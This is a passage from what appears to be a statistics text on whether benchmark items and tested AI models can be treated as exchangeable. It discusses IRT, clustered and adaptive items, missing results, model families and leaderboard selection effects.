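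Readers who want to know how a model would do on other subjects like MMLU's need the wide intervals. Those interested only in these 57 subjects can leave out the variation between subjects, and the narrow intervals are about right for them.

Lin and colleagues also consider an evaluator who wants the full MMLU score but can afford to run only n of the N questions. If a model's hidden success rate is higher than expected, the score on the subset and the full score both rise by the same amount, so this uncertainty cancels in the difference between them. With probability at least 95%, the two scores differ by no more than

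√[(N − n)/(2nN) × ln 40].

| Questions run | Guaranteed half-width | Largest actual 95% error among the six models |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 8.5 points | 6.2 points |
| 1,000 | 4.1 points | 3.0 points |
| 5,000 | 1.54 points | 1.11 points |
| 10,000 | 0.7 points | 0.5 points |

A subset of 5,000 questions, or 36% of the benchmark, is enough to estimate the full score to within 1.54 points. The bound allows up to 5% of such subsets to exceed that error, but at most 0.7% did for any of the six models.

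If the evaluator chooses the subset at random, the guarantee does not depend on an exchangeable source, because the random choice supplies the symmetry. An inequality that the statistician Robert Serfling proved in 1974 covers random draws without replacement from any fixed list of results. For 5,000 questions, it also gives a half-width of 1.54 points. However, the guarantee covers only the score on these 14,042 questions. For the gap between two models on the same subset, the guaranteed half-width doubles, since the difference between two results ranges from −1 to 1.

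### Few models and many items

Psychologists developed IRT for tests with thousands of test-takers and perhaps a few dozen questions, but AI benchmarks usually have far more items than models. In the MMLU-Pro matrix, with 48 models and 12,257 items, one model's average score has a standard error of at most 0.45 points if the items are independent draws. The success rate on one item comes from only 48 results, so its standard error can reach 7.2 points even if the models are independent draws.

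Adding items does not solve this problem, because each new item has its own unknown difficulty and slope. The WILD dataset has 65 models and 109,564 items, so a 2PL model must estimate more than 219,000 item parameters, two from each column of 65 results. Repeated runs do not solve it either, because querying the same model again may reduce the noise in its answers but does not add an independent test-taker (Takayama and Shimizu, 2026, *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*).

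Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, tested how much the small number of models matters. They took item parameters and ability distributions from six widely used benchmarks and simulated response matrices under three IRT models, so the true values were known. Across 18,000 simulation conditions, they compared four estimation tools from recent benchmark studies:

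- marginal maximum likelihood, which averages over an assumed distribution of abilities;
- Markov chain Monte Carlo, which draws many plausible sets of parameters;
- variational inference, which replaces the exact distribution of the parameters with a simpler one;
- a neural estimator with two parallel networks.

The classical tools could become infeasible on large benchmarks. The tools that could handle large benchmarks sometimes gave unreliable item parameters and model rankings when there were few models or when abilities did not follow a bell curve. Abilities on real benchmarks may be skewed or clustered, as in the running example with its two kinds of model. Separate exchangeability allows any distribution of abilities, so a tool that assumes a bell curve adds a restriction, and a few dozen models provide little evidence for correcting that assumption.

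One common response is to add information from outside the table. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) fits the 2PL model with prior distributions on the slopes and difficulties, which pull extreme estimates towards typical values. This stabilises the estimates, but those for items with few results depend partly on the analyst's choice of prior.

With many models, the item parameters become much more stable. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) analysed 1,000 open-weight models on all 14,042 MMLU questions. It split the models at random into two groups of 500 and estimated the questions' difficulties separately in each. The two sets of estimates had a correlation of 0.992. But the 1,000 models included only 869 distinct ones, which covered 50 combinations of model family and size. Both groups therefore contained close relatives of the same models, so the correlation is weaker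 evidence about how difficult the questions would be for a new family.

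## Are benchmark items exchangeable?

Error bars for generalized accuracy treat the items on a test as draws from one population. In the Aldous-Hoover representation, f(α, U_i, V_j, W_ij), this means the item variables V_j have the same distribution and are independent of each other and of the model variables U_i. It also means one result never directly affects another. Real benchmarks can violate each of these conditions.

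### Difficulty and file order

Items can differ in difficulty and still be exchangeable, as long as their column numbers don't indicate which ones are hard. Numbering them in file order is fine if that order carries no information about the items, for example because the developer sorted the questions by a random identifier.

An analyst can also shuffle the columns before starting, which makes their order uninformative. This does no harm if the aim is to estimate the average score on the benchmark. But if the original order was informative, shuffling discards evidence about the next item.

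### Items in order of difficulty or date

Suppose a benchmark lists 100 items from easiest to hardest, and a model's probability of success falls steadily from 0.9 on the first to 0.1 on the last:

p_j = 0.9 − 0.8 (j − 1)/99.

The average is 0.5. Under exchangeability, every column would have the same probability of holding a 1, but here item 1 is nine times as likely as item 100 to hold a 1. The distribution of V_j changes with j, so the function f would need the position j as an extra argument.

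An evaluator who runs only the first 20 items to save money should expect a score of about 82%. Treating those items as a random sample of the 100 gives a standard error of √(0.82 × 0.18/20) × √(1 − 20/100), or 7.7 points. The estimate is 32 points above the score on all 100 items, or more than four standard errors. Choosing the 20 items at random removes this bias. Random selection does not help to predict item 101 if the developer keeps adding harder items, since the predicted success rate is 50% based on the shuffled table but about 10% based on the trend.

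The same problem arises when a benchmark lists its items by length or date. LiveCodeBench collects problems from programming competitions and adds new ones over time. As Stanford AIMS Lab points out, ability estimates from different periods are not directly comparable unless evaluators link them to a common scale, a step psychometricians call equating. Later problems may be harder, and models are less likely to have seen them in training.

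The order of the items can be informative even if every column has the same success rate. In the running example, a strong model solves easy items with probability 0.9 and hard ones with probability 0.5. Suppose items 1 and 2 always have the same difficulty, as do items 3 and 4, and so on. A strong model then solves both items 1 and 2 with probability ½ (0.81 + 0.25) = 0.53, but both items 2 and 3 with probability 0.7² = 0.49. Exchangeability requires this probability to be the same for every pair of columns. A file that lists its items subject by subject violates exchangeability in the same way.

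### Questions that affect each other

The function f has no argument for a model's earlier answers. This is reasonable if the evaluator asks each question in a fresh conversation. If several questions share one conversation, the earlier answers become part of the input for the later ones.

Suppose a model answers the first question correctly with probability 0.7. It answers the second correctly with probability 0.8 if its first answer was correct and 0.5 if it was wrong. The probability of a correct answer followed by a wrong one is 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14, while the probability of a wrong answer followed by a correct one is 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15. Exchangeability requires these probabilities to be equal because the sequences differ only in order, so the two answers are not exchangeable.

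Some effects of earlier results do preserve the symmetry. Imagine an agent with a memory that has solved s of its first t tasks and solves the next with probability (s + 1)/(t + 2). Any sequence of n results with k successes then has probability

k! (n − k)!/(n + 1)!,

whatever the order. An agent without a memory, whose fixed success probability θ comes from a uniform distribution between 0 and 1, produces exactly the same probabilities. But the two agents differ in an important way. If we erase the first agent's memory and start again, its long-run success rate may be completely different, because it depends on luck in the first few tasks. The second agent would return to the same θ. Exchangeable results from a single run therefore do not establish that an agent has a stable capability.

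In interactive tests, such as website navigation by an agent, an item is a whole episode. Stanford AIMS Lab notes that an episode's difficulty can depend on the model's own earlier actions, whereas standard IRT assumes item parameters are the same for every model. Individual steps are not suitable as columns, because step 5 may not exist for a model that failed at step 4, and two models that reach it may face different situations. Evaluators can avoid this problem by counting each episode as one item and resetting the environment and the agent's memory between episodes. This does not work for testing how an agent copes with days of connected work, because the connections between tasks are part of the test.

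A model may also change during an evaluation. Stanford AIMS Lab cites a study by Chen, Zaharia and Zou in which GPT-4's accuracy on certain tasks fell from 84% to 51% within three months. If a provider updates a model halfway through a benchmark, the result on each item depends on when the evaluator ran it. Running the items in a different random order for each model at least prevents such updates from making the same items look hard for every model.

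### Adaptive tests

An adaptive test chooses each item based on the model's earlier answers. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) uses this method and selects items by their Fisher information, which measures how much a result would improve the ability estimate. For an item with slope s in the 2PL model, the Fisher information is s² p(1 − p), where p is the probability of success at the current ability estimate. If all items have the same slope, the most informative item is one that the model has an even chance of solving. The items therefore get harder as the model keeps succeeding and easier as it keeps failing.

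In an adaptive test, the columns of the table are not exchangeable if column 2 holds each model's second result. Suppose the test starts with an easy item, then gives a hard item after a success and another easy one after a failure. If a strong model solves easy items with probability 0.9 and hard ones with probability 0.5, its chance of success falls from 0.9 on the first item to 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.54 on the second. In a long adaptive test with a wide range of items, every model ends up solving roughly half of the items it is given, so plain accuracy is almost useless for ranking models.

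Alternatively, each column can represent a particular item, which leaves most of the table empty. The complete table, including the answers that models would have given to the items they never saw, may still be exchangeable. It is also still possible to estimate ability. Suppose a model with ability θ receives items j_1, ..., j_T and its results are x_1, ..., x_T. The probability of this record is

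∏_t P(j_t | earlier items and results) × ∏_t P(x_t | θ, j_t).

The first product describes the choice of items. Since the choice depends only on results already on record, this product does not contain θ, and it cancels when we compare how well two values of θ explain the record. The second product is the same as if the items had been fixed in advance. This argument requires that the item parameters are accurate and that earlier answers affect later ones only through the choice of items.

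### Labels known in advance

Benchmark items often come with labels, such as the subject, the intended difficulty or the time a skilled person needs. An analyst who knows that one task takes a programmer five minutes and another takes eight hours would not treat the two as interchangeable. The items can then be at most conditionally exchangeable, which means that the distribution stays the same if we reorder only items with the same label. With two easy items and two hard ones, this allows 2! × 2! = 4 of the 24 possible reorderings. The function f then takes the label as an extra argument, which is equivalent to having a separate response function for each group.

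If the developer draws the labels at random along with the items, we can treat the label as part of the item and recover full exchangeability. More often, developers choose the mix of labels deliberately, and predictions then depend on that mix. In the running example, the average success rate is 80% on easy items and 30% on hard ones, which gives 55% for an equal mix. On a new version with four hard items for every easy one, the average would be 0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 30% = 40%.

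Some benchmarks have difficulty levels by design. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026) presents ProofGrid, which has 15 tasks in which models write, check and complete formal proofs. The tasks range from foundational to "frontier challenges", whose names end in "-c". Anyone who knows this convention expects a lower success rate on the "-c" tasks before any model has attempted them.

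Subject labels are less informative. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* tested how well features of an MMLU question predict its difficulty for 1,000 models. On held-out questions, word count explained 0.6% of the variance in difficulty, nine measures of text complexity explained 3.3%, and subject explained 13.5%. A small language model's numerical summary of the question and its answer options explained 12.7%, or 16.0% together with the subject. A stronger model might predict difficulty better, but an analyst with only this information can't predict about five sixths of the variation, so exchangeability within a subject is a reasonable starting point.

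Labels can also help predict which models do well on an item. The same study split MMLU into 3,153 questions on science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM) and 10,889 on other subjects, and estimated a correlation of 0.965 between models' abilities on the two parts. For many purposes, this is close enough to a single ability, but the top 50 models by overall score leave out about 22% of the top 50 by STEM ranking. STEM and history questions are therefore not interchangeable for someone choosing a model for engineering.

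### Clusters of items

Reading tests often ask several questions about one passage. Other tests generate many questions from one template by changing the names and numbers, and software benchmarks take many tasks from the same code repository. The V_j of such items are not independent, because a hard passage makes all its questions harder. For item j in cluster c, we can write

X_icj = f(α, U_i, V_c, V_cj, W_ic, W_icj).

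V_c affects every model's results on all items in cluster c, while W_ic affects only model i's results on those items, for example if model i misreads the passage. The distribution stays the same if we reorder whole clusters, or items within a cluster, but not if we move an item from one cluster to another.

A test gives less information when its questions are clustered. Suppose the strong model answers 100 questions, ten on each of ten passages, and each passage is equally likely to be easy or hard. Each result has a variance of 0.21, and two results from the same passage have a covariance of 0.04. The variance of the score is (0.21 + 9 × 0.04)/100 = 0.0057, so its standard error is 7.5 points, compared with 4.6 if the results were independent. About 37 independent questions would give an equally precise score.

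MMLU's developers wrote its questions in blocks by subject. There are 57 subjects, so *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* puts the effective sample size "closer to 57 than to 14,042". The figure depends on what is being estimated. Given how much Gemma 2 9B's accuracy varied between subjects in the previous section, all 14,042 questions would estimate its accuracy on a wider population of subjects about as precisely as 470 independent questions.

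Clusters may also exist without explicit labels. *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (2025) represents each question as a point in space, with similar texts close together, and calculates the Hopkins statistic, which is around 0.5 for randomly scattered points and approaches 1 for tight clusters. It was above 0.6 for every benchmark or subject category within a benchmark that the study tested. This is only indirect evidence, because similar texts need not produce correlated results, and few collections of real questions would look like random points.

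Items can even form clusters because they have the same correct answer. Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, analysed 1,348 language models on 5,761 items from BIG-Bench Hard (BBH). They extended the Rasch model by placing models and items on a two-dimensional map:

log-odds of success = ability of model i − difficulty of item j − distance between i and j.

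The same models do relatively well on items that are close together on the map. In one task, models must say whether a series of directions leads back to the starting point. Its 250 items formed two separate groups, one containing the 145 items with the answer "No" and the other the 105 items with the answer "Yes".

A model's accuracy can depend heavily on which option is correct. On a task about humorous misspellings of names, two versions of the 7-billion-parameter model Mistral solved 109 and 113 of the 250 items. But one was about 30 percentage points more accurate when the correct option was A, and the other was about 35 points more accurate when it was C. In a separate test of 18 models on four benchmarks, Luo and colleagues found that items with the same answer clustered more strongly when the scoring compared option labels such as A and B than when it compared the full text of the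 options, so the clusters depend partly on the scoring method.

Luo and colleagues then estimated how much such tendencies contributed to each model's score. When they removed this contribution from the ranking, two models whose totals differed by only 14 items moved hundreds of places in opposite directions. These results are compatible with exchangeability if the analyst doesn't know the answer key, because V_j can include an item's correct answer and U_i can include a model's preference for certain answers. They conflict with the Rasch model, however, because it treats equally difficult items as interchangeable for every AI model.

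### Local dependence on the Open LLM Leaderboard

Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, ran the most extensive search for links between items that a few abilities cannot explain. They used the Open LLM Leaderboard's records up to March 2025, which contain 87.9 million results from 4,287 submitted models on items from six benchmarks: MMLU-Pro, BBH, GPQA, IFEval (following instructions), MuSR (reasoning about long stories) and the hardest level of MATH.

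Hardy and colleagues mainly used confirmatory factor analysis, which tests whether a few hidden factors can account for the correlations between items. They compared six factor structures, including a bifactor structure, in which each item depends on a general factor and on a separate factor for its benchmark. Fitting all the items at once was not feasible, so they drew 400 random sets with a few items from each benchmark and fitted every structure to each set. They also repeated the fits after shuffling the benchmark labels among the items.

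| Structure | Fit (CFI) | Change after shuffling labels | Accuracy on held-out results (AUC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six unrelated benchmark factors | 0.344 | −0.231 | 0.95 |
| One general factor | 0.760 | not applicable | 0.90 |
| General factor acting through benchmark factors | 0.803 | −0.025 | 0.94 |
| Six correlated benchmark factors | 0.804 | −0.025 | 0.73 |
| Bifactor | 0.843 | −0.046 | 0.95 |
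| Bifactor with correlated benchmark factors | 0.886 | −0.017 | 0.77 |

The comparative fit index (CFI) is 1 for a perfect fit, and researchers usually look for at least 0.95. The AUC is the probability that a structure gives a higher chance of success to a randomly chosen correct result than to a randomly chosen wrong one. The most flexible structure fits the correlations best but predicts held-out results poorly, so Hardy and colleagues preferred the simpler bifactor structure.

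Every structure assumes local independence, so the results on two items should be uncorrelated once we know the factors. To test this, Hardy and colleagues calculated for each pair of items how much the fit would improve if the structure allowed a leftover correlation, and how large that correlation would be. They found leftover correlations under all six structures. The structures mostly underestimated the links between items from different benchmarks. The main exception was the link between IFEval and MuSR, which they overestimated. Models that used a chat template tended to do better on the IFEval factor and worse on the MuSR factor, so some training methods may help with one and harm the other.

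Leftover correlations are compatible with exchangeability. The Aldous-Hoover theorem guarantees independence only given everything in U_i and V_j, which may include far more than seven factors. Hardy and colleagues show that a trait missing from the structure, such as how reliably a model follows the required answer format, produces leftover correlations between all the items it affects. In the theorem, this trait is part of U_i. If it has variance σ² and affects items a and b with strengths b_a and b_b, the leftover covariance is b_a b_b σ².

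Shuffling the benchmark labels gives more direct evidence about exchangeability. It made the fit worse for every structure that uses labels. If items from all six benchmarks were exchangeable, the true labels would fit no better than random ones, so items from different benchmarks are not exchangeable for someone who knows where they come from. But the loss of fit was small in all but one structure, and the true labels left many correlations unexplained, so sorting items by benchmark does not remove all the dependence.

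The tests probably overstate how certain the leftover correlations are, because the factor analysis treats submissions as independent when many are fine-tuned, merged or compressed versions of a few base models. Hardy and colleagues allow for such relationships only in their other two analyses. In the first, differences between benchmarks accounted for 43% of the variance in models' benchmark scores, and differences between the contributors who submitted the models for about 9%. In the second, they estimated each model's general factor after allowing for its size, training type and contributor. The resulting ranking correlated at 0.86 with the leaderboard's, but only one model from the leaderboard's top 1% stayed in the top 1%.

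*Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) found much less dependence within single benchmarks. It measured dependence with Yen's Q3, the correlation between two items' results after subtracting what each model's ability predicts. The average Q3 was 0.004 on HellaSwag, a test of choosing plausible sentence endings, and 0.002 on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. After a standard adjustment, only 1% of item pairs on HellaSwag and 0.2% on GSM8K exceeded 0.20. Those pairs probably did so because their items shared a template or topic.

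Such low figures suggest that most pairs of items are close to independent given ability, but even a tiny average correlation matters in a long test. With 1,000 items and an average correlation of 0.004, the variance of a model's average score around the value its ability predicts is 1 + 999 × 0.004, or about five, times what it would be if the items were independent. This estimate is rough because some of that 0.004 may come from errors in the ability estimates.

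### Missing cells

LiveCodeBench's table has about 8,500 empty cells, because older models were never run on the later problems. Let R_ij be 1 if cell (i, j) has a result and 0 if it is empty. If R were independent of the results, the filled cells would be a fair sample of the table. But R_ij depends on the dates of the model and the problem, and both may be related to success.

The results and gaps together can still be exchangeable if we don't know the dates, because we can then treat the dates as part of U_i and V_j. But a model's average over its filled cells no longer estimates its average over all items.

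In the running example, such an average can make the strong and weak models look equal. Suppose the strong model is new and attempts equal numbers of easy and hard items, while the weak model is old and attempted only the easy ones. The strong model scores ½ (90% + 50%) = 70%, the same as the weak model, which would score 40% on the full benchmark. The table has no results for old models on new items, so any estimate for those cells depends entirely on the assumed form of φ.

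*The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure* (Kang, 2026) used simulations to measure how badly such gaps distort rankings. In the main experiment, ten systems attempted ten items, with 100 trials per cell. Kang varied the share of missing cells from 0 to 70% and the difference in difficulty between the easiest and hardest items from 0.5 to 5 on the log-odds scale. The table below gives the lowest rank correlation with the true order across all 150 combinations.

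| Method | Which cells are missing | Lowest rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | Random | 0.77 |
| Plain average | Related to difficulty | 0.24 |
| 2PL model | Related to difficulty | 0.993 |

In a smaller simulation of eight cybersecurity products and six types of attack, a third of the cells were missing. One weak product faced only easy attacks, and the best product faced mostly hard ones. The rank correlation for plain averages was 0.809 in all 20 repetitions, so the error came from the pattern of gaps rather than chance in the results.

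These simulations show that plain averages can fail, but they are weak evidence that the 2PL model would succeed on a real benchmark. Kang generated the data from a 2PL model, which favours that method, and each simulation had at most 12 systems and ten items. The only simulation based on language models had no missing cells. Even under these conditions, the 2PL model needed some overlap, with each system tested on at least two items and each item given to at least three systems.

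LiveCodeBench is missing 11% of its cells, far fewer than Kang's worst cases. But the gaps are concentrated in certain models, and those that attempted only 713 of the 1,055 problems are missing 32% of their results. A simple way to compare them with newer models is to use only the problems that all the models attempted. This removes the bias but excludes the most recent problems, which models are least likely to have seen in training.

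Other benchmarks have gaps for other reasons. Stanford AIMS Lab lists high costs, which limit tests of expensive models, and closed models that evaluators cannot run on their own computers. It also mentions models that nobody tests on a benchmark because they would probably do badly. This last kind of gap is the hardest to correct for. An adaptive test also chooses items according to how well a model is likely to do, but it bases those choices only on recorded results. If a developer skips a benchmark because of results from private test runs, the reason is not in the table, and fitting an IRT model to the filled cells will not remove the bias.

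## Are the tested models exchangeable?

If we treat the rows of a response matrix as exchangeable, we treat the next AI model as another draw from the process that produced the earlier ones. Items might come from a procedure for writing questions, but models come from a few developers who build new systems out of old ones, choose which to release and often know the tests in advance.

### A sample of systems or a list of products

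One can view the tested models as a sample from a population of possible systems, such as all those that developers could build with current methods, or as a fixed list of named products. A company choosing between two products wants to know about those two, whatever population they might represent. A regulator who wants to predict how the next system will do on a test needs a population, or some other link between that system and the tested ones.

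Nobody draws models at random from a population. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu et al., 2026) describes a public collection of evaluation results covering 22,235 models. Its rows are whatever contributors uploaded, so an open model with hundreds of modified copies can fill hundreds of rows, while an unreleased system fills none. An average over the rows therefore depends on which models people choose to modify and upload.

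A single model can also have several results on one test. The language model LLaMA 65B scored both 63.7 and 48.8 on MMLU because evaluators used different testing software. A population of rows is thus a population of pairs, each consisting of a model and a way of testing it.

### Sampled test-takers and stochastic subjects

Psychometricians faced a similar choice about what the probabilities in IRT refer to. Holland (1990), in *On the sampling theory foundations of item response theory models*, contrasts two interpretations. Under the random sampling interpretation, a probability of 0.7 means that 70% of test-takers with a given ability would solve the item. Under the "stochastic subject" interpretation, it means that one particular test-taker has a 70% chance of solving it.

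Georg Rasch's *An Individualistic Approach to Item Analysis* takes the stochastic-subject approach. It first assumes that each subject has some probability of answering each item correctly, which requires no population of subjects. This assumption is hard to verify for people, who may remember a question when they see it again, but a language model can answer the same question repeatedly in fresh conversations.

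*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) ran each model six times on each of 544 prompts that are easy for most people. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite was right 68.7% of the time. If it had that same chance on every prompt, it would be right four times out of four on 22% of prompts. The actual figure was 52.6%, so its chance of success varies greatly between prompts. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was right 97.8% of the time and right four times out of four on 97.5% of prompts, so its few failures were nearly all repeatable.

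If a model always gives the same answer to an item, its probability of solving that item is 0 or 1 under the stochastic-subject interpretation. A smooth IRT curve can then describe only a population of models, in which some models with a given ability solve the item and others do not.

Holland also separates estimating θ, the ability, from estimating predictors of θ. This distinction affects the estimates in the running example, where strong models solve 70% of items and weak ones solve 40%. Suppose a model solves seven out of ten items. If it is one product on a fixed list, the natural estimate of its generalized accuracy is 70%. If it is a random draw from the population, whose average is 55%, part of its high score is probably luck. The variance between models is 0.0225, and the variance due to chance in a ten-item score is also 0.0225 on average. The best linear prediction therefore weights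 70% and 55% equally and is 62.5%. A different population would give a different prediction from the same ten answers.

### What survives when the rows are fixed

If the models are a fixed list but the items are exchangeable, de Finetti's theorem still applies, with a whole column as one draw. For m models, a column is a string of m zeros and ones. The probability of the table is

P(x) = ∫ ∏_j G(x_1j, ..., x_mj) ν(dG),

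where G is an unknown distribution over the 2^m possible strings. This formula has no row variable U_i and no response function φ.

G is enough to define each named model's generalized accuracy, the accuracy gap between any two models, and how often both fail the same item. The paired standard errors from the earlier section on finite tables remain valid because they rely on sampling items, not models. An item's success rate is still the share of these models that solved it.

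Without model exchangeability, G supports no inference about a model outside the list. It gives no probability that a new model will solve item 12, even if all the listed models solved it, and no distribution of abilities or average for "current AI models" in general. An analyst can still fit a Rasch model to the listed models' responses, but using the estimated item difficulties for a new model requires assuming that they apply to that model too.

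### How many models are in a hundred rows?

Many rows come from the same base model, the model that a developer trains first and then adapts. One base model can lead to several sizes, successive versions, copies fine-tuned on specialized data, and agents with different scaffolds. Running the same model at different settings can also create separate rows. Kelly and colleagues, for example, fitted a 2PL model to an earlier set of results from 26 combinations of model and reasoning effort, the amount of computation a model uses before it answers.

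Suppose a table has 100 models, ten from each of ten families, and we want to know an item's success rate in a wider population of families. Let σ² be the variance of one result, and ρ the correlation between two results from the same family on this item. Each result correlates with nine others, so the variance of the item's average is

(σ²/100) (1 + 9ρ).

This is the variance that 100/(1 + 9ρ) independent models would give. If ρ is 1, the 100 models are worth exactly ten.

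To see where ρ might come from, suppose the item depends on one fact that half of all base models know. The table below shows how the effective number of models varies with how strongly the base model's knowledge affects its descendants.

| Chance of success if the base model knows the fact, or does not | Correlation ρ | Equivalent independent models | Standard error of success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
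| 0.95 or 0.05 | 0.81 | 12 | 14.4 points |
| 0.80 or 0.20 | 0.36 | 24 | 10.3 points |
| 0.70 or 0.30 | 0.16 | 41 | 7.8 points |
| 0.50 or 0.50 | 0 | 100 | 5.0 points |

Ten models from ten different families would give a standard error of 15.8 points, so in the first case the other 90 models reduce the error very little. Even an unlimited number of descendants of the same ten base models would provide only as much information as 10/0.81, or 12.3, independent models. The same limit affects estimates of an item's difficulty and slope, since those also depend on differences between models.

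Unequal family sizes reduce precision further. If one family has 55 of the 100 models, nine others have five each, and ρ is 1, the plain average is only as precise as an average of about three independent models. Giving each family equal weight brings that number back to ten.

The effective number also depends on what the analyst wants to predict. In the first row of the table, the standard error is 14.4 points for models from new families but 2.2 points for further models from the same ten families. The second figure leaves out the variation between families, which does not matter if the families stay the same.

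### Known and unknown families

Models can be exchangeable even if they come from families. Suppose ten families supply all models, each new model belongs to one of them at random, and the analyst does not know which. The rows are then exchangeable, and U_i can include the model's family. Two models from one family tend to fail the same items because their row variables, which the response function φ takes as input, include the same family. The variable α, shared by the whole table, includes the characteristics of the ten families. The analyst can learn more about these ten from a larger table, but not what ten different families would have been like, because the table contains only one draw of α.

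Once the analyst knows the families, the symmetry holds at most within each family, as with labelled items. If the families as wholes are also interchangeable, a result has the same form as for clustered items, with the roles of models and items swapped:

X_gij = f(α, U_g, U_gi, V_j, W_gj, W_gij)

for model i of family g on item j. U_g represents the family's general strength, and W_gj its particular success or failure on item j.

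There is evidence that W_gj matters. *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?* (Li, 2026) cites a study of the Open LLM Leaderboard that compared descendants of two base-model families, Llama and Qwen, after matching them on total score. In five of six benchmarks, more than a third of the items strongly favoured one family. The study also sorted held-out questions by two features that predicted which family they would favour. On BBH and MuSR, this turned a near-tie between the families into gaps of six to eleven points in either direction. A difference in U_g alone could not produce gaps in both directions, because it would favour the same family on every item.

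### Later models tend to be better

Successive versions are not interchangeable even within a family. Kelly and colleagues tested three versions of several model lines. The table gives single-try accuracy at the highest effort tested.

| Model line | Oldest | Middle | Newest |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Sol 5.6, 6.1, 6.2 | 87.2% | 96.1% | 97.3% |
| Gemini Flash 3, 3.6, 3.8 | 77.3% | 83.8% | 87.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, 5, 5.5 | 71.3% | 81.3% | 91.2% |
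| Claude Sonnet 4.6, 5, 5.5 | 60.0% | 66.6% | 91.7% |

Accuracy rises at every step in all four model lines. If the rows were exchangeable, each line would have a one in six chance of being in rising order, and all four would be with probability 1/1,296. This overstates the evidence somewhat, because Kelly and colleagues used Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 to select prompts, which may have lowered those models' scores. For the other two lines alone, the probability is 1/36. The trend also has exceptions, such as GPT-6 Luna, which scored 74.8% against 75.9% for GPT-5.6 Luna, though the effort settings differed.

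An analyst who does not know the models' release dates can treat them as part of U_i, just as with item dates. But this does not help predict the next model's results, because the analyst knows it will be newer than all the others. Under exchangeability, a new agent would have one chance in 135 of beating all 134 agents in the SWE-bench Verified matrix, ignoring ties. Anyone who expects new flagship models to set records more often than that does not regard them as exchangeable with old ones.

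*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark of 2,500 expert-level questions, on which the eight models tested scored between 2.7% and 13.4%. Phan, Gatti and colleagues wrote that models could plausibly exceed 50% by the end of 2025, because scores on earlier benchmarks had risen quickly. If the next model had been exchangeable with the eight tested, it would have had only a one-in-nine chance of scoring above even 13.4%.

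### Who enters the table

Developers choose which models to submit to a leaderboard, and they can base that choice on private results. *Design*, another chapter of the Stanford AIMS Lab's textbook, mentions concerns that developers selectively deploy models suited to the queries on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two models' answers. It also notes that choosing the top-scoring model partly selects for luck.

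Suppose a developer has ten variants, each exactly as good as the strong model in the running example. The developer tests them all on the same 50 easy and 50 hard items and publishes only the highest score. The standard error from chance within items is 4.1 points, and the best of ten independent scores lies about 1.54 standard errors above average. The developer would therefore publish a score of about 76%, although every variant has a true accuracy of 70%.

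If every developer did this, the published rows might still be exchangeable with each other, but they would not be exchangeable with an independent test of a model that nobody had selected for its score. If only some developers did it, and the analyst knew which, the published rows would not be exchangeable even with each other.

In rankings based on head-to-head votes, entering one model can also change the order of others. Suppose model A beats B 45% of the time, and both beat C 60% of the time. A's average win rate is 52.5% and B's is 57.5%. The developer of A now enters a weak model D, which loses to A 90% of the time but to B only 60%. A's average rises to 65% and B's to 58.3%, so A overtakes B although neither model has changed.

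*Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) tested this tactic, called strategic nomination, on data from LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena). Strategic nomination, strategic voting and strategic prompting could all move models substantially in the rankings. The dataset was smaller than the full LMArena rankings, and the researchers did not try the attacks on the live site for ethical reasons.

### Questions kept because particular models failed them

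Some developers make a benchmark harder by removing questions that certain models can answer. How this affects those models' rows depends on why they failed the questions that remain.

Suppose the strong model from the running example attempts each of 50 easy and 50 hard items once, and the developer keeps only the items the model fails. On average, it fails five easy items and 25 hard ones. The table shows expected scores on those 30 items.

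| Model and answers | All 100 items | The 30 kept items |
|---|---|---|
| Filter model, same answers | 70% | 0% |
| Filter model, new answers, if failures were chance | 70% | 57% |
| Filter model, new answers, if failures are lasting | 70% | 0% |
| Another strong model | 70% | 57% |
| Weak model | 40% | 20% |

The filter lowers every model's score because most of the kept items are hard. It lowers the filter model's score further only if the benchmark reuses that model's old answers or the model's failures would persist on a second run. In the Aldous-Hoover representation, this depends on how much of W_ij would stay the same on that run. The kept items can still be exchangeable with each other, since the same rule was applied to all of them. But the filter model's row is no longer exchangeable with the other strong model's row, unless the failures were due to chance and the filter model answers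 the items again.

Before anyone could submit a question to HLE, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 attempted it. If it had no image, o1-mini and o1-preview attempted it too. A short-answer question passed only if every model got it wrong, but a multiple-choice question could pass if one model got it right, to allow for a lucky guess. More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 questions for human review, and the final 2,500 came from these.

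Phan and colleagues say the low scores are "partially by design" and attribute the remaining successes to inconsistency between runs. They do not estimate the penalty for the filter models. On questions without images, the four main filter models scored between 2.3% and 7.8%, and four models not used in the filter scored between 3.2% and 13.4%. Three of these four were reasoning models, which would probably have done well anyway. The fourth, Grok 2, scored 3.2%, between GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the questions were hard for at least one model that was not used to filter them. Estimating the penalty would require both groups' scores on the questions before filtering.

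The filter for Humanity's First Exam was much weaker. Each original prompt had to produce at least one error in 20 attempts, four by each of five models (GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite), so a single failure by one model could keep a prompt in. A prompt that all five solved 98% of the time would still have a 33% chance of passing the filter. For variants of these prompts, Kelly and colleagues added Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.8 to the five models.

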